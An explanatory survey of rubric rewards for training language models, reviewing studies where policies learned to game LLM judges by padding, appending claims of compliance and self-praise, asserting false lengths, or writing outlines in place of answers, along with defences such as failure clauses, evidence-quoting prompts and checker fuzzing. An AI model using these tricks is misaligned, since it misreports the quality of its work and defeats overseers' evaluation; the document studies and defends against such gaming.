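There is little evidence on how these negative items affect a policy trained on them. A policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained on the doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one they trained on rubrics that a model had written from reference answers scored 35.9%. The expert rubrics therefore brought no visible advantage on this benchmark, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative items.

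When a rubric sums its criteria, the policy can also offset a negative criterion's deduction by adding more content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a stricter form of negative criterion called a *failure clause*. The researchers had a model rewrite each rubric as two to five broad criteria, each ending with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for that criterion. Under this reward, recommending the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of leaving it unchanged.

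The effect on training was smaller. Policies trained with the rewritten criteria averaged 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, while those trained after the researchers deleted sentences stating failure conditions averaged 34.5. Keeping those sentences gave better results in all three pairs of runs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers deleted only sentences with certain explicit phrases and so left some failure conditions in.

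### General requirements against padding

A developer who can't list every mistake can add one broad requirement to every rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* added one after early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Under this requirement, the response must address the request directly "without excessive or off-topic information", and its tone must suit the context. The requirement has the maximum importance score of 100.

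The universal requirement's influence depends on the length of the checklist. One of the checklists, for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, has five items with a total weight of 420. Adding the universal requirement, with a weight of 100, would make it 19% of the new total. In a rubric with 30 items of equal weight, one more item of the same weight would make up only 3%, and a policy could easily gain more by padding than it would lose by failing that item.

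The trained model improved on all five benchmarks in the study. But the researchers report no run without the universal requirement, so their results don't show whether that requirement stopped the overviews.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did test its general criterion this way. The criterion raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten criteria. The score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria did not fall. The researchers gave the general criterion between a sixth and a third of the total weight. They don't count it as part of their method because it rewards nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria, so the policy was partly trained on what the test measures.

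The training judge applied this criterion badly. It failed 54.0% of the original model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those verdicts and found about half unjustified. The judge reacted mainly to added material. Inserting terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion probably helped because it penalized padding, even though many verdicts were wrong. It would do little against a short answer that leaves out the main point.

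Another option is to add the same negative criteria, a fixed list of known faults, to every rubric. *Rubric Dropout* objects to this approach, which a system called RIFL uses, because somebody has to write the criteria.

A general rule can also apply inside each criterion. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans. Each plan had its own ten-item rubric, and seven guidelines applied to all plans, including "No overlooked flaws" and "Cost and effort efficient". For each item, the judge had to list the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violated, and the item counted as met only if that list was empty. A plan therefore could not earn credit for mentioning something if that part was flawed, even if the rest of the plan was good.

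They tested the guidelines and the specific rubrics on a small policy, with the stronger model Claude 4 Sonnet as the final grader. The policy met 12.0% of the rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. It met 19.8% when trained without the guidelines and 20.9% when trained without the specific rubrics. The drop from removing the guidelines is the largest effect of a general rule in any of these studies, but the final grader also applied the guidelines, so the policy trained without them was graded on a standard it had never been rewarded for meeting.

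Because their early policies wrote much longer plans, Goel and colleagues set a limit of 750 words instead of relying on the guidelines to prevent padding. They deducted a full point, equal to a perfect rubric score, from any plan that exceeded the limit.

They then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from a larger trained model with those of the original. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons but found them more feasible in only 36.4%, partly because of unnecessary steps and complexity. The guideline on cost and effort should have discouraged this. During training, the judge's ratings on that guideline rose steadily, while Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings of the plans fell.

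## Can a rule stop a judge from rewarding claims of compliance?

A policy can learn to add claims to its responses that they deserve credit. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening early in experiments at Meta that trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy began to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving high scores.

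In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy also learned to raise its reward with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", while its accuracy collapsed.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) counted claims of compliance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO several times, each time with a different system supplying the rubrics and verdicts. Two of the systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare two responses and pick the better one. Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, scores each response separately and can run a short program, for example to count words. They tested the trained models on two sets of instructions, IFEval and MulDimIF.

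| Source of the reward | Explicit claims in 541 IFEval responses | Compliance statements in 1,200 MulDimIF responses | Capitalisation rules broken (MulDimIF) | IFEval prompts fully obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 1 | 14 | 4% | 72.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 56 | 228 | 63% | 63.4% |
| Rubric-RM | 1 | 47 | 34% | 75.0% |
| ReVeR (two versions) | 2 | 20–25 | 4–7% | 76.0% |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM claimed compliance far more often than the original policy but complied less often. Part of the drop in compliance came from the added text. For example, if a user wants everything in lower case, a closing sentence with capital letters breaks the rule. IFEval also has a looser score, which accepts a response if it passes after its first line, last line or bold type is removed. Under that score, the Rubric-ARM policy scores 12 points higher and matches the original.

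Some instructions are hard to check by reading alone. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and Rubric-ARM's judge preferred a response with 13 to one with 16 in all six comparisons. A judge that can't count may have to rely mostly on what the response claims about itself, but those claims don't affect a program's count.

The evidence is too weak to credit the programs with preventing the exploit, though. Rubric-RM's judge also has no programs, yet its policy made only one explicit claim of compliance on IFEval. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so a second run of any of these systems might give different results.

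### Two more criteria in every rubric

*AdvancedIF* puts its rule about claims in the rubrics rather than in the judge prompt. It adds two criteria to every rubric. The first is whether the model gave "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second is whether the response is complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

They illustrate the effect with a kindergarten teacher who wants up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the two criteria writes five jokes, adds a note in brackets after each listing requirements that the joke meets, and then writes a paragraph of self-assessment. It then revises one joke, prints the whole set again, announces a final version and starts over, until the text breaks off. The policy trained with the two criteria writes five jokes and stops.

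According to He and colleagues, the criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", but their only evidence is a short qualitative description and this one pair of responses. They do not report how many responses contained such claims with and without the criteria. Even a short run without such claims would prove little, because the policy that Wang and colleagues rewarded for self-praise took over 450 steps to exploit the bonus.

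The criteria seem to have removed the commentary without making the policy follow the instructions any better, at least in this example. The teacher asked for about half of the jokes to mention fruit or vegetables. All five do in the clean response, and four do in the response full of self-assessment.

The judge also has to read the criterion loosely to cover the claim that prompted it, because "All instructions are followed" is only four words long, which is hardly "very verbose".

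### A better judge and a stricter reward

He and colleagues made two other changes that could have reduced the claims. One was to train the judge on human annotations. Annotators had marked criteria as met or not met for thousands of responses and explained each verdict. The researchers first trained a copy of Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these annotations, then used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the humans'. Its agreement with humans, measured by the F1 score (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the imitation stage and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

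They report that policies gamed the untrained judge more readily, but the evidence is again one pair of responses. A user asks for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the untrained judge writes the invitation, adds a tally of its exclamation marks, and then rewrites the whole invitation repeatedly. The policy trained with the better judge writes one invitation and stops, but it uses ten exclamation marks.

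He and colleagues don't say whether the run with the untrained judge included the two extra criteria. If it did, the criteria failed in that run, and the clean responses are largely due to the trained judge.

The other change was to the reward, which was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Failing any one criterion, including the added one on self-evaluation, therefore earned a response nothing. The policy's average score on the researchers' benchmark was 51.4 before training, 53.6 after training with a reward for the share of criteria met, and 58.1 after training with the all-or-nothing reward.

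That comparison provides little evidence about gaming, because the benchmark passes a response only if it meets every criterion, which is the same measure the all-or-nothing reward used in training. The policy rewarded for the share of criteria it met scored higher than the all-or-nothing policy on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4) and lower on the other two categories.

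### A separate filter for self-praise

Three months before *AdvancedIF*, researchers at Ant Group described a stricter defence in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). They were training Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks such as creative writing and empathetic conversation. In the early stages, which covered only a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and used these to write a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric", which they applied in all later stages of training.

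The resulting prompt has the judge look for two habits, praise of the user's question and praise of the response itself. It defines both narrowly:

- Opening praise counts only if the first sentence is about the question and compliments it. "This is a great question" qualifies. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field.
- Self-evaluation counts if the text calls the response something favourable, as in "This is a high-quality response". It also counts if a remark that starts with "Note:", or a passage in bold, praises the response.

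The judge copies the offending text into its output, so a person can check the verdict. A response with either habit scores zero, whatever its other merits.

This filter runs separately from quality grading, which is probably an advantage. A claim of compliance works by convincing the judge that the response meets a criterion. If the judge's only task is to find such claims, there is no criterion for the claim to influence.

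However, the patterns are narrow. Read literally, they would miss "all instructions are followed", which doesn't mention the response or contain a word of praise. A judge might still flag it, since the prompt also mentions "praising or affirming" statements more generally. The rubrics for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ban self-justification in general.

Huang and colleagues at Ant Group report that training became much more stable after they added the filter. Sudden jumps in reward had previously made some runs useless to continue, and with the filter they could train for longer. They give no figures and describe no matching run without the filter, so the evidence is about as weak as in *AdvancedIF*.

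### The same judge with a stricter prompt

*OPD Before RL* reports measurements from small Qwen2.5 models that Wang and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained on science questions. The judge used the short prompt that has no rule about claims. The researchers prepared the policy for reinforcement learning in two ways. In the *imitation run*, which they call SFT + RL, the policy first learned to copy complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the *distillation run*, the policy wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which could also see the rubric, showed it how likely each possible next word should be. Both runs then used reinforcement learning with the same judge.

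At step 600 of reinforcement learning, a search for responses that mentioned the rubric or made statements about their own correctness, structure or length flagged 75.2% of responses in the imitation run and 1.7% in the distillation run.

One question required a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, for particles that must keep a minimum distance from each other. The policy from the imitation run described a derivation instead of giving one: "The combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z". It also wrote that "the answer is at least 7000 words long" and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it 1.000, full marks. The policy from the distillation run wrote out formulas and got 0.648.

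The claim about length was almost certainly false, because the judge's input was limited to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the question and the rubric.

The policy wrote about "rubric criteria" even though it never saw a rubric. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of compliance, which the policy copied and the judge then rewarded. They had told the larger model to maximise its score under the rubric and not to mention the rubric, points or scoring, but they had not forbidden it to call its own answer complete or well organised.

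To measure how much the claims had raised scores, the researchers had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged responses with a revised prompt. They instructed the judge to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote the response for every content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

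| Stage | Mean score, imitation run |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.830 |
| Revised prompt | 0.422 |
| Revised prompt and check of the quotations | 0.404 |

Regraded responses lost an average of 0.57. About 96% of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, before anyone checked a quotation. Qwen3-32B could therefore distinguish a derivation from a description of one, but it hadn't done so under the original prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, kept accepting refusals based on an invented platform rule even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt to target them. A missing derivation is probably easier to notice than a false premise.

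The revised prompt introduced the ban on crediting claims and the requirement to quote passages together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The ban alone might have achieved little, and the judge may have become stricter because it had to find a passage to quote.

The same procedure lowered the distillation run's score from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge regraded only the flagged responses, which made up 1.7% of the total, so the average could not have fallen by more than about 0.017. The small drop is therefore not strong evidence that the distillation run was clean, because the comparison depends on how well the keyword search found the claims.

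In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini used a longer prompt of the same kind to grade every response to 500 held-out science questions. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the imitation method scored 0.815 and the distillation method scored 0.829. These scores may come from a different point in training, but the much smaller gap is a reason not to treat the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 as the typical effect of such claims.

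### How the evidence prompt works

The prompt for GPT-4o-mini is the most detailed rule against claims of compliance in any of these studies. The judge receives the response with numbered lines and gives two verdicts on each criterion. One is the verdict of an ordinary grader, and the other leaves out anything that only looks like an answer. The prompt lists five kinds of text that earn no credit by themselves:

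- remarks addressed to the grader, such as mentions of the rubric or the score
- statements that the response is correct, complete or long enough
- plans that list what an answer should contain
- wording or keywords copied from a criterion without the required explanation
- repetition and padding.

If a particular passage supports a verdict, the judge must quote it exactly and give the line number. A script then compares the quotation with the line, down to the punctuation, so the judge can't invent evidence. The judge omits the quotation for criteria that concern the whole response, such as tone.

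The prompt also limits the judge's penalties. The judge must not penalise headings, summaries or ordinary mistakes as gaming, and may withdraw credit only when the substitution is clear and its confidence is high. Because "a self-certifying sentence must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere", a response that contains both a full derivation and a boast about it keeps its marks for the derivation.

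An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the response. The script can't check whether they support the verdict, so that still depends on the judge. Requiring a quotation also doesn't help with criteria that require something to be absent. For example, no passage can show that a response contains no false statements, so the judge has nothing to quote and might still be swayed by a claim such as "all figures have been checked".

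### How much a claim should cost

The defences differ in how they treat a response once the judge notices a claim of compliance. Under the GPT-4o-mini prompt, the claim neither raises nor lowers the score. Under the Ant Group filter, the response loses its whole reward. He et al. made the absence of such claims one criterion among several, so a response that makes one loses everything under their all-or-nothing reward, but would lose little if they rewarded the share of criteria met.

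Suppose a rubric used in training has eight equally weighted criteria, and an honest response meets six. Unless a rule prevents it, adding a claim of compliance leads the judge to credit the other two as well, which raises the reward from 6/8 to 8/8.

| Rule | No claim | Claim, judge notices | Claim, judge misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.75 | – | 1.00 |
| Claims earn no credit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
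| Ninth criterion bans claims, reward is the share met | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Ninth criterion bans claims, all or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Any claim scores zero | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the policy benefits from the claim even when the judge detects it. The response fails the ninth criterion, but the judge still marks the other two as met because of the claim, so the policy gains two criteria and loses one.

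If a rule only tells the judge to give no credit for claims of compliance, making a claim never lowers the reward. Training then doesn't discourage claims, and any claim that the judge mistakenly credits can raise the reward. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an honest response that misses a criterion already gets zero, so adding a claim can't reduce its reward. If no response in the group actually meets every criterion, GRPO can reinforce only the responses whose claims fooled the judge, even if a claim works just one time in ten.

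Scoring any claim as zero while keeping partial credit for honest work remains effective with the most missed claims. In this example, a claim raises the score on average only if the judge misses more than three out of four. But the protection weakens on harder questions. If an honest response would earn only 0.10, a claim raises the average score once the judge misses more than one in ten. The exploit would take hold on difficult tasks, as it did in the mathematics experiments.

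### Answers that only describe an answer

*OPD Before RL* used the stricter prompt to regrade responses from a policy that had never trained against it. The prompt would have withheld much of the reward from those responses, but the regrading can't show what the policy would have learned next. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick a policy used most, the policy soon switched to another.

Another run in *OPD Before RL* suggests one possible next step. The researchers instructed the larger model to write a complete answer using the rubric, and no longer mentioned maximising a score. After imitating these answers, the policy learned a different trick in reinforcement learning, which was to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer.

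For example, a user asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, a way of reorganising files on older disks. The response told the reader to "discuss the performance implications" and provide a numerical example and a final answer, but gave none of the explanation. The judge scored it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading with a demand for evidence lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

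These outlines contain no praise and need not claim anything, so the self-evaluation criterion in *AdvancedIF* and the Ant Group filter would probably both let them through. If the judge must quote the required content as evidence, outlines and boasts both fail because that content is missing, and the judge doesn't need to recognise the trick.

The weakness is broader than either trick, because judges can also give credit for generic statements that don't meet the criterion. In a test reported in *MetaRubric*, GPT-5.5 took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and deleted everything that met a given criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a criterion requires the response to ask where a heart patient lives, because check-up schedules vary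 by region. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. A ban on claims of compliance would not help there, since the response makes none.

*MetaRubric* makes the training reward depend on evidence. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. If a confident claim gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for containing the information, its score is 0.1. A separate score for the whole response caps the reward if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere.

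Policies trained this way scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, than policies trained with a fixed judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, they gained 2 to 3 points. These gains come from the whole method, which also revises the rubrics during training and adds a second reward. For that reward, a small separate model answers factual questions using only the policy's response, so a response without the facts gets little reward, however complete it claims to be. The second reward is useful because one judge supplies all three scores for each criterion, so a claim that distorts one score could distort the others too.

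## What does an exclusion rule cost when it is too broad or too vague?

A rule meant to stop gaming can also take credit away from honest answers. Moonshot AI warned of such a side effect in its model Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

### Kimi K2's two bans

Kimi K2 judged its own answers on tasks without an automatic check, such as creative writing. One copy of the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and another ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Moonshot first trained the judge on preference data and then, during reinforcement learning, kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers to keep its more subjective verdicts grounded.

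The judge worked from general rubrics on clarity, conversation and tone, and from rubrics that Moonshot's annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. It also had two bans intended to prevent reward hacking:

- A response must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!"
- It must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. Describing its content is allowed.

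When a judge compares answers in pairs, a single banned phrase can decide which of two otherwise equally good answers wins.

*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* reports that Moonshot acknowledges its rules favour answers that sound "confident and assertive", even where the question is ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this to its bans, which discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to its clarity rubric, which calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice.

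The first reason is surprising because neither ban mentions hedging, and "I might be wrong" doesn't praise the response or explain why it is good. But it is a comment about the response, so a judge could easily stretch a ban on self-justification to cover it. The second reason involves an inclusion rule, so dropping both bans would probably not remove the whole tendency.

In the example of the baby with a fever, a good answer might begin, "I can't tell from a message how ill your baby is, so have her examined today." The uncertainty is the reason for the advice. A judge that treats the statement of uncertainty as a forbidden disclaimer might rank this answer below one that confidently attributes the fever to a cold.

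Moonshot describes this as a potential side effect and gives no figures for it, so its size is unknown.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose a judge applying an exclusion rule flags 90% of gaming answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. How often its flags are right depends on how common gaming is, as the table shows for 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are gaming | Gaming answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
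|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 5% | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 75% | 675 | about 12 | 98% |

The top and bottom rows are realistic because they are close to the shares of responses that the keyword search in *OPD Before RL* flagged in its two runs.

Most of the rule's flags are therefore wrong early in training, when gaming is rare, and most become right later if gaming spreads. But if the rule works, gaming never spreads, and most flags stay wrong for the whole run. A developer who reads a sample of the flagged answers would then find mostly honest ones and might delete a rule that was preventing gaming.

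The harm from wrong flags depends on what the flagged answers have in common. If the 49 honest answers are a random selection, the flags add noise, which mostly slows learning. But if they are the answers that express uncertainty, the policy learns to stop expressing it.

GRPO can strongly reinforce that lesson. Suppose eight honest answers to the same question all deserve 0.60, but the judge gives one of them zero because it contains a disclaimer. After GRPO's adjustment, that answer gets about −2.5 and the others get about +0.35 each. If the judge had deducted only 0.05, the adjusted scores would be exactly the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. The size of the penalty matters only when the scores also vary for other reasons.

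A developer can also limit how much of the reward one flag affects. The Ant Group filter cancels the whole reward, which is defensible only because it defines the two banned habits so narrowly. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cancel only one broad criterion, and the response keeps its credit on the others. This reduces the harm from a wrong flag, but it also weakens the penalty when the flag is correct.

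### Narrow bans and general ones

Kimi K2's ban on opening compliments is narrow. The judge needs to read only the beginning of the response, and two careful readers would nearly always agree on the verdict. The ban is also easy to get around, because a policy could move the compliment to the second sentence.

The *AdvancedIF* criterion against "weird artifacts" is general enough that it could cover a trick nobody has seen yet, but the judge has to interpret "weird" and may do so differently from one response to the next.

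*Are We Grading Properly?* lists both faults among its rubric defects. A criterion is *subjective* if it relies on a term such as "weird" without tying it to anything a judge can check. It is *misaligned or rigid* if it grades the wrong thing or is stricter than the user's request justifies.

Kimi K2's second ban, which forbids explaining how the response fulfilled the request, could be rigid in some conversations. If a user asks for a cover letter and a short note on how it meets each requirement in the job advertisement, the ban forbids the note even though the user asked for it. An exception for explanations that the user requests would fix this.

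*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* argues that a few tightly defined rules leave less room for reward hacking, and cites the model's high rankings for writing and emotional intelligence. Those rankings reflect everything Moonshot did to train the model, so they are weak evidence about the effect of two bans. The blocking experiments by Lyu and colleagues are more direct evidence, and they suggest narrow rules are not enough when a judge has several weaknesses.

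### How judges read an ambiguous rule

The evidence is better on how inconsistently judges apply general rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and rewrote them as requirements for a response. They then asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

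For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

The researchers also tested whether judges tend to read rules narrowly, by their wording, or broadly, by their purpose. They had each judge apply every rule both ways and picked out the cases where the two readings gave opposite verdicts. With no instruction on how to read the rules, all five judges sided with the broad reading more often on average.

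A broad reading of an exclusion rule would catch more disguised gaming, but it would also penalise more honest answers. Such a reading could explain how a ban on self-justification came to cover hedging. However, judges may be less likely to read bans broadly than other rules. The researchers single out two rules that most judges read narrowly, and both are bans, one on toxicity and racism and the other on offending non-Western traditions.

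Giving all five judges the same instruction on how to read a rule generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. The best instruction varied from rule to rule. A developer could therefore add a sentence stating what a ban covers, such as "Apply this only to praise of the response, not to statements of uncertainty", and test whether it helps.

Rewording the rules had a larger effect. A small model proposed new wordings, and one judge applied each version under twelve different reading instructions. The table shows the disagreement score, which is 0 if all twelve readings give the same verdict.

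| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
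| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the five revisions turn a duty into a ban, which probably reduces disagreement partly because a ban requires less. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so readers can disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly passes the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture.

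Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning in the five above. But in a rubric the change would matter, because it replaces a presence-based criterion with an absence-based one, which an empty answer can meet. The two revisions that kept a positive duty reduced disagreement just as much, so a rule can be clear without becoming a ban.

Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. All twelve readings could agree on a verdict that the rule's author would reject.

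### Penalising faults instead of missing strengths

Developers can try to keep vague exclusions out of the rubric from the start. The rubric-writing prompt in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), a project on research agents, includes the instruction that negative criteria should "identify clear failure modes, not absence of excellence".

An exclusion rule such as "recommends aspirin" describes a clear failure that a judge can locate in a specific sentence, whereas "is not reassuring enough" describes a missing strength. Nearly every answer could be more reassuring, so the judge has to choose where to draw the line and could penalise almost any honest answer.

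The research-agent prompt also forbids mirrored criteria, such as rewarding clear explanations and also penalizing unclear ones. If a rubric gives 3 points for listing the warning signs and deducts 3 for omitting them, the gap between listing and omitting them is 6 points, twice what the author probably intended.

The advice should allow exceptions, since some omissions are dangerous enough to deserve a penalty, such as failing to send a feverish two-month-old to a doctor. Because the advice is one instruction in a long prompt, the project's overall results can't show how much it helps.

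A similar problem can arise when a negative criterion also mentions what a good answer would do, because the judge might penalise an answer for lacking that feature. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, tells the judge in its prompt that such remarks are only background.

### Does telling a judge to ignore something work?

Many judge prompts tell the judge to disregard a specific feature. One of the prompts in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) says, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar sentence about the order of the answers. On length, it goes further and advises telling the judge to penalise anything unnecessary.

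*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on three judges and seven misleading features, with 500 cases per feature. In most tests, the judge chose between a correct answer and a wrong one that had the misleading feature. In the fake-citation test, for example, a plain, correct answer said that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, while the wrong answer cited an invented 2021 paper showing that phones die.

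The standard prompt already included a general instruction to avoid bias. The other prompt named the feature and explained why it should not count. The table shows how much naming the feature changed the judge's accuracy, in percentage points. For order, it shows the change in how often the judge gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places.

| Feature to ignore | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 26B |
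|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claims about majority opinion | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 |
| Positive tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Order | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Length | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The warning helped a great deal against fake citations but did almost nothing about length or formatting. Formatting left little room for improvement, since all three judges already resisted it at least 91% of the time. But Gemma 4 was right in only 76% of the length cases, and the warning didn't help. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it instead reviewed its own verdict for bias and decided again, so it was evidently able to tell the right answer from the longer one.

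The gain on fake citations may be partly misleading. The answer with the citation was wrong in every such case, so a judge that rejected any answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether the warning also made judges reject correct answers with real sources, which is the error that matters for an honest policy.

Yin and colleagues included a safeguard in some of their instructions. In the one on confident wording, they tell the judge not to be swayed by certainty, and also not to penalise an answer for "expressing doubt or using qualifiers". A similar sentence in Kimi K2's rules might have reduced the bias towards confident answers.

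Formatting may matter more in training than these results suggest. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and lists and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of the pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Formatting therefore seems to influence judges most when the answers are otherwise equal. Such answers could be common within a GRPO group, because the same policy wrote all the responses. Soumik recommends standardising the formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but did not test that instruction.

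The same experiments show why one instruction about length can't suit every judge. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Telling all five to penalise length might correct the first three but make Claude Sonnet 4 too harsh on answers that need to be long.

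The effect of a warning can also depend on the task. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave five models a system prompt with four warnings, including one against following the crowd. When the material included a false claim about what most people think, the prompt raised average accuracy by 19 points on human preference data but lowered it by 2 points on chemistry questions. A vaguer prompt, which only told the model to check itself for bias, raised accuracy by less on the preference data (10 points) but also raised it on chemistry (8 points).

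Sometimes a judge can't disregard what it has read, even when told to. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, and included in some prompts a low score that an earlier judge had supposedly given. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included that score, by as much as 0.71 points. In a follow-up with one model and one task, a warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect, although a warning did improve accuracy in a separate test on industry data.

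A developer can avoid that problem by leaving the earlier score out of the prompt. A script can also strip headings and bold type before the judge sees a response, so the judge doesn't have to follow an instruction to ignore them. Differences in length are harder to remove, because shortening a response can delete the part that deserves credit.

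## How can the rules be tested and repaired before training?

Before training starts, a developer can write bad answers on purpose and see which ones earn credit. This is similar to *fuzzing*, in which programmers feed a program many awkward inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to the scripts that check answers in reinforcement learning.

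### Fuzzing a checker

Ray generated wrong answers of known types, such as answers that mention the right number but end with a different one, and ran each through a lenient script and a strict one. If the lenient script accepted a wrong answer that the strict one rejected, the lenient script was missing a rule.

Adding the rules one at a time showed which ones mattered. The most lenient mathematics script, which took the first number it found, accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. A developer could test a judge prompt the same way, by adding one rule, regrading the same answers and counting how many grades change.

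A test needs good answers as well as bad ones, because a judge that marks every criterion as not met would get a perfect score on bad answers alone. Similarly, a standard tool for checking structured data rejected all 80 of Ray's wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

Fuzzing a judge is harder than fuzzing a script because a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, and open-ended tasks have no strict script to compare it with. The developer therefore has to test the judge on answers that somebody deliberately made bad, so that the bad answers are known in advance.

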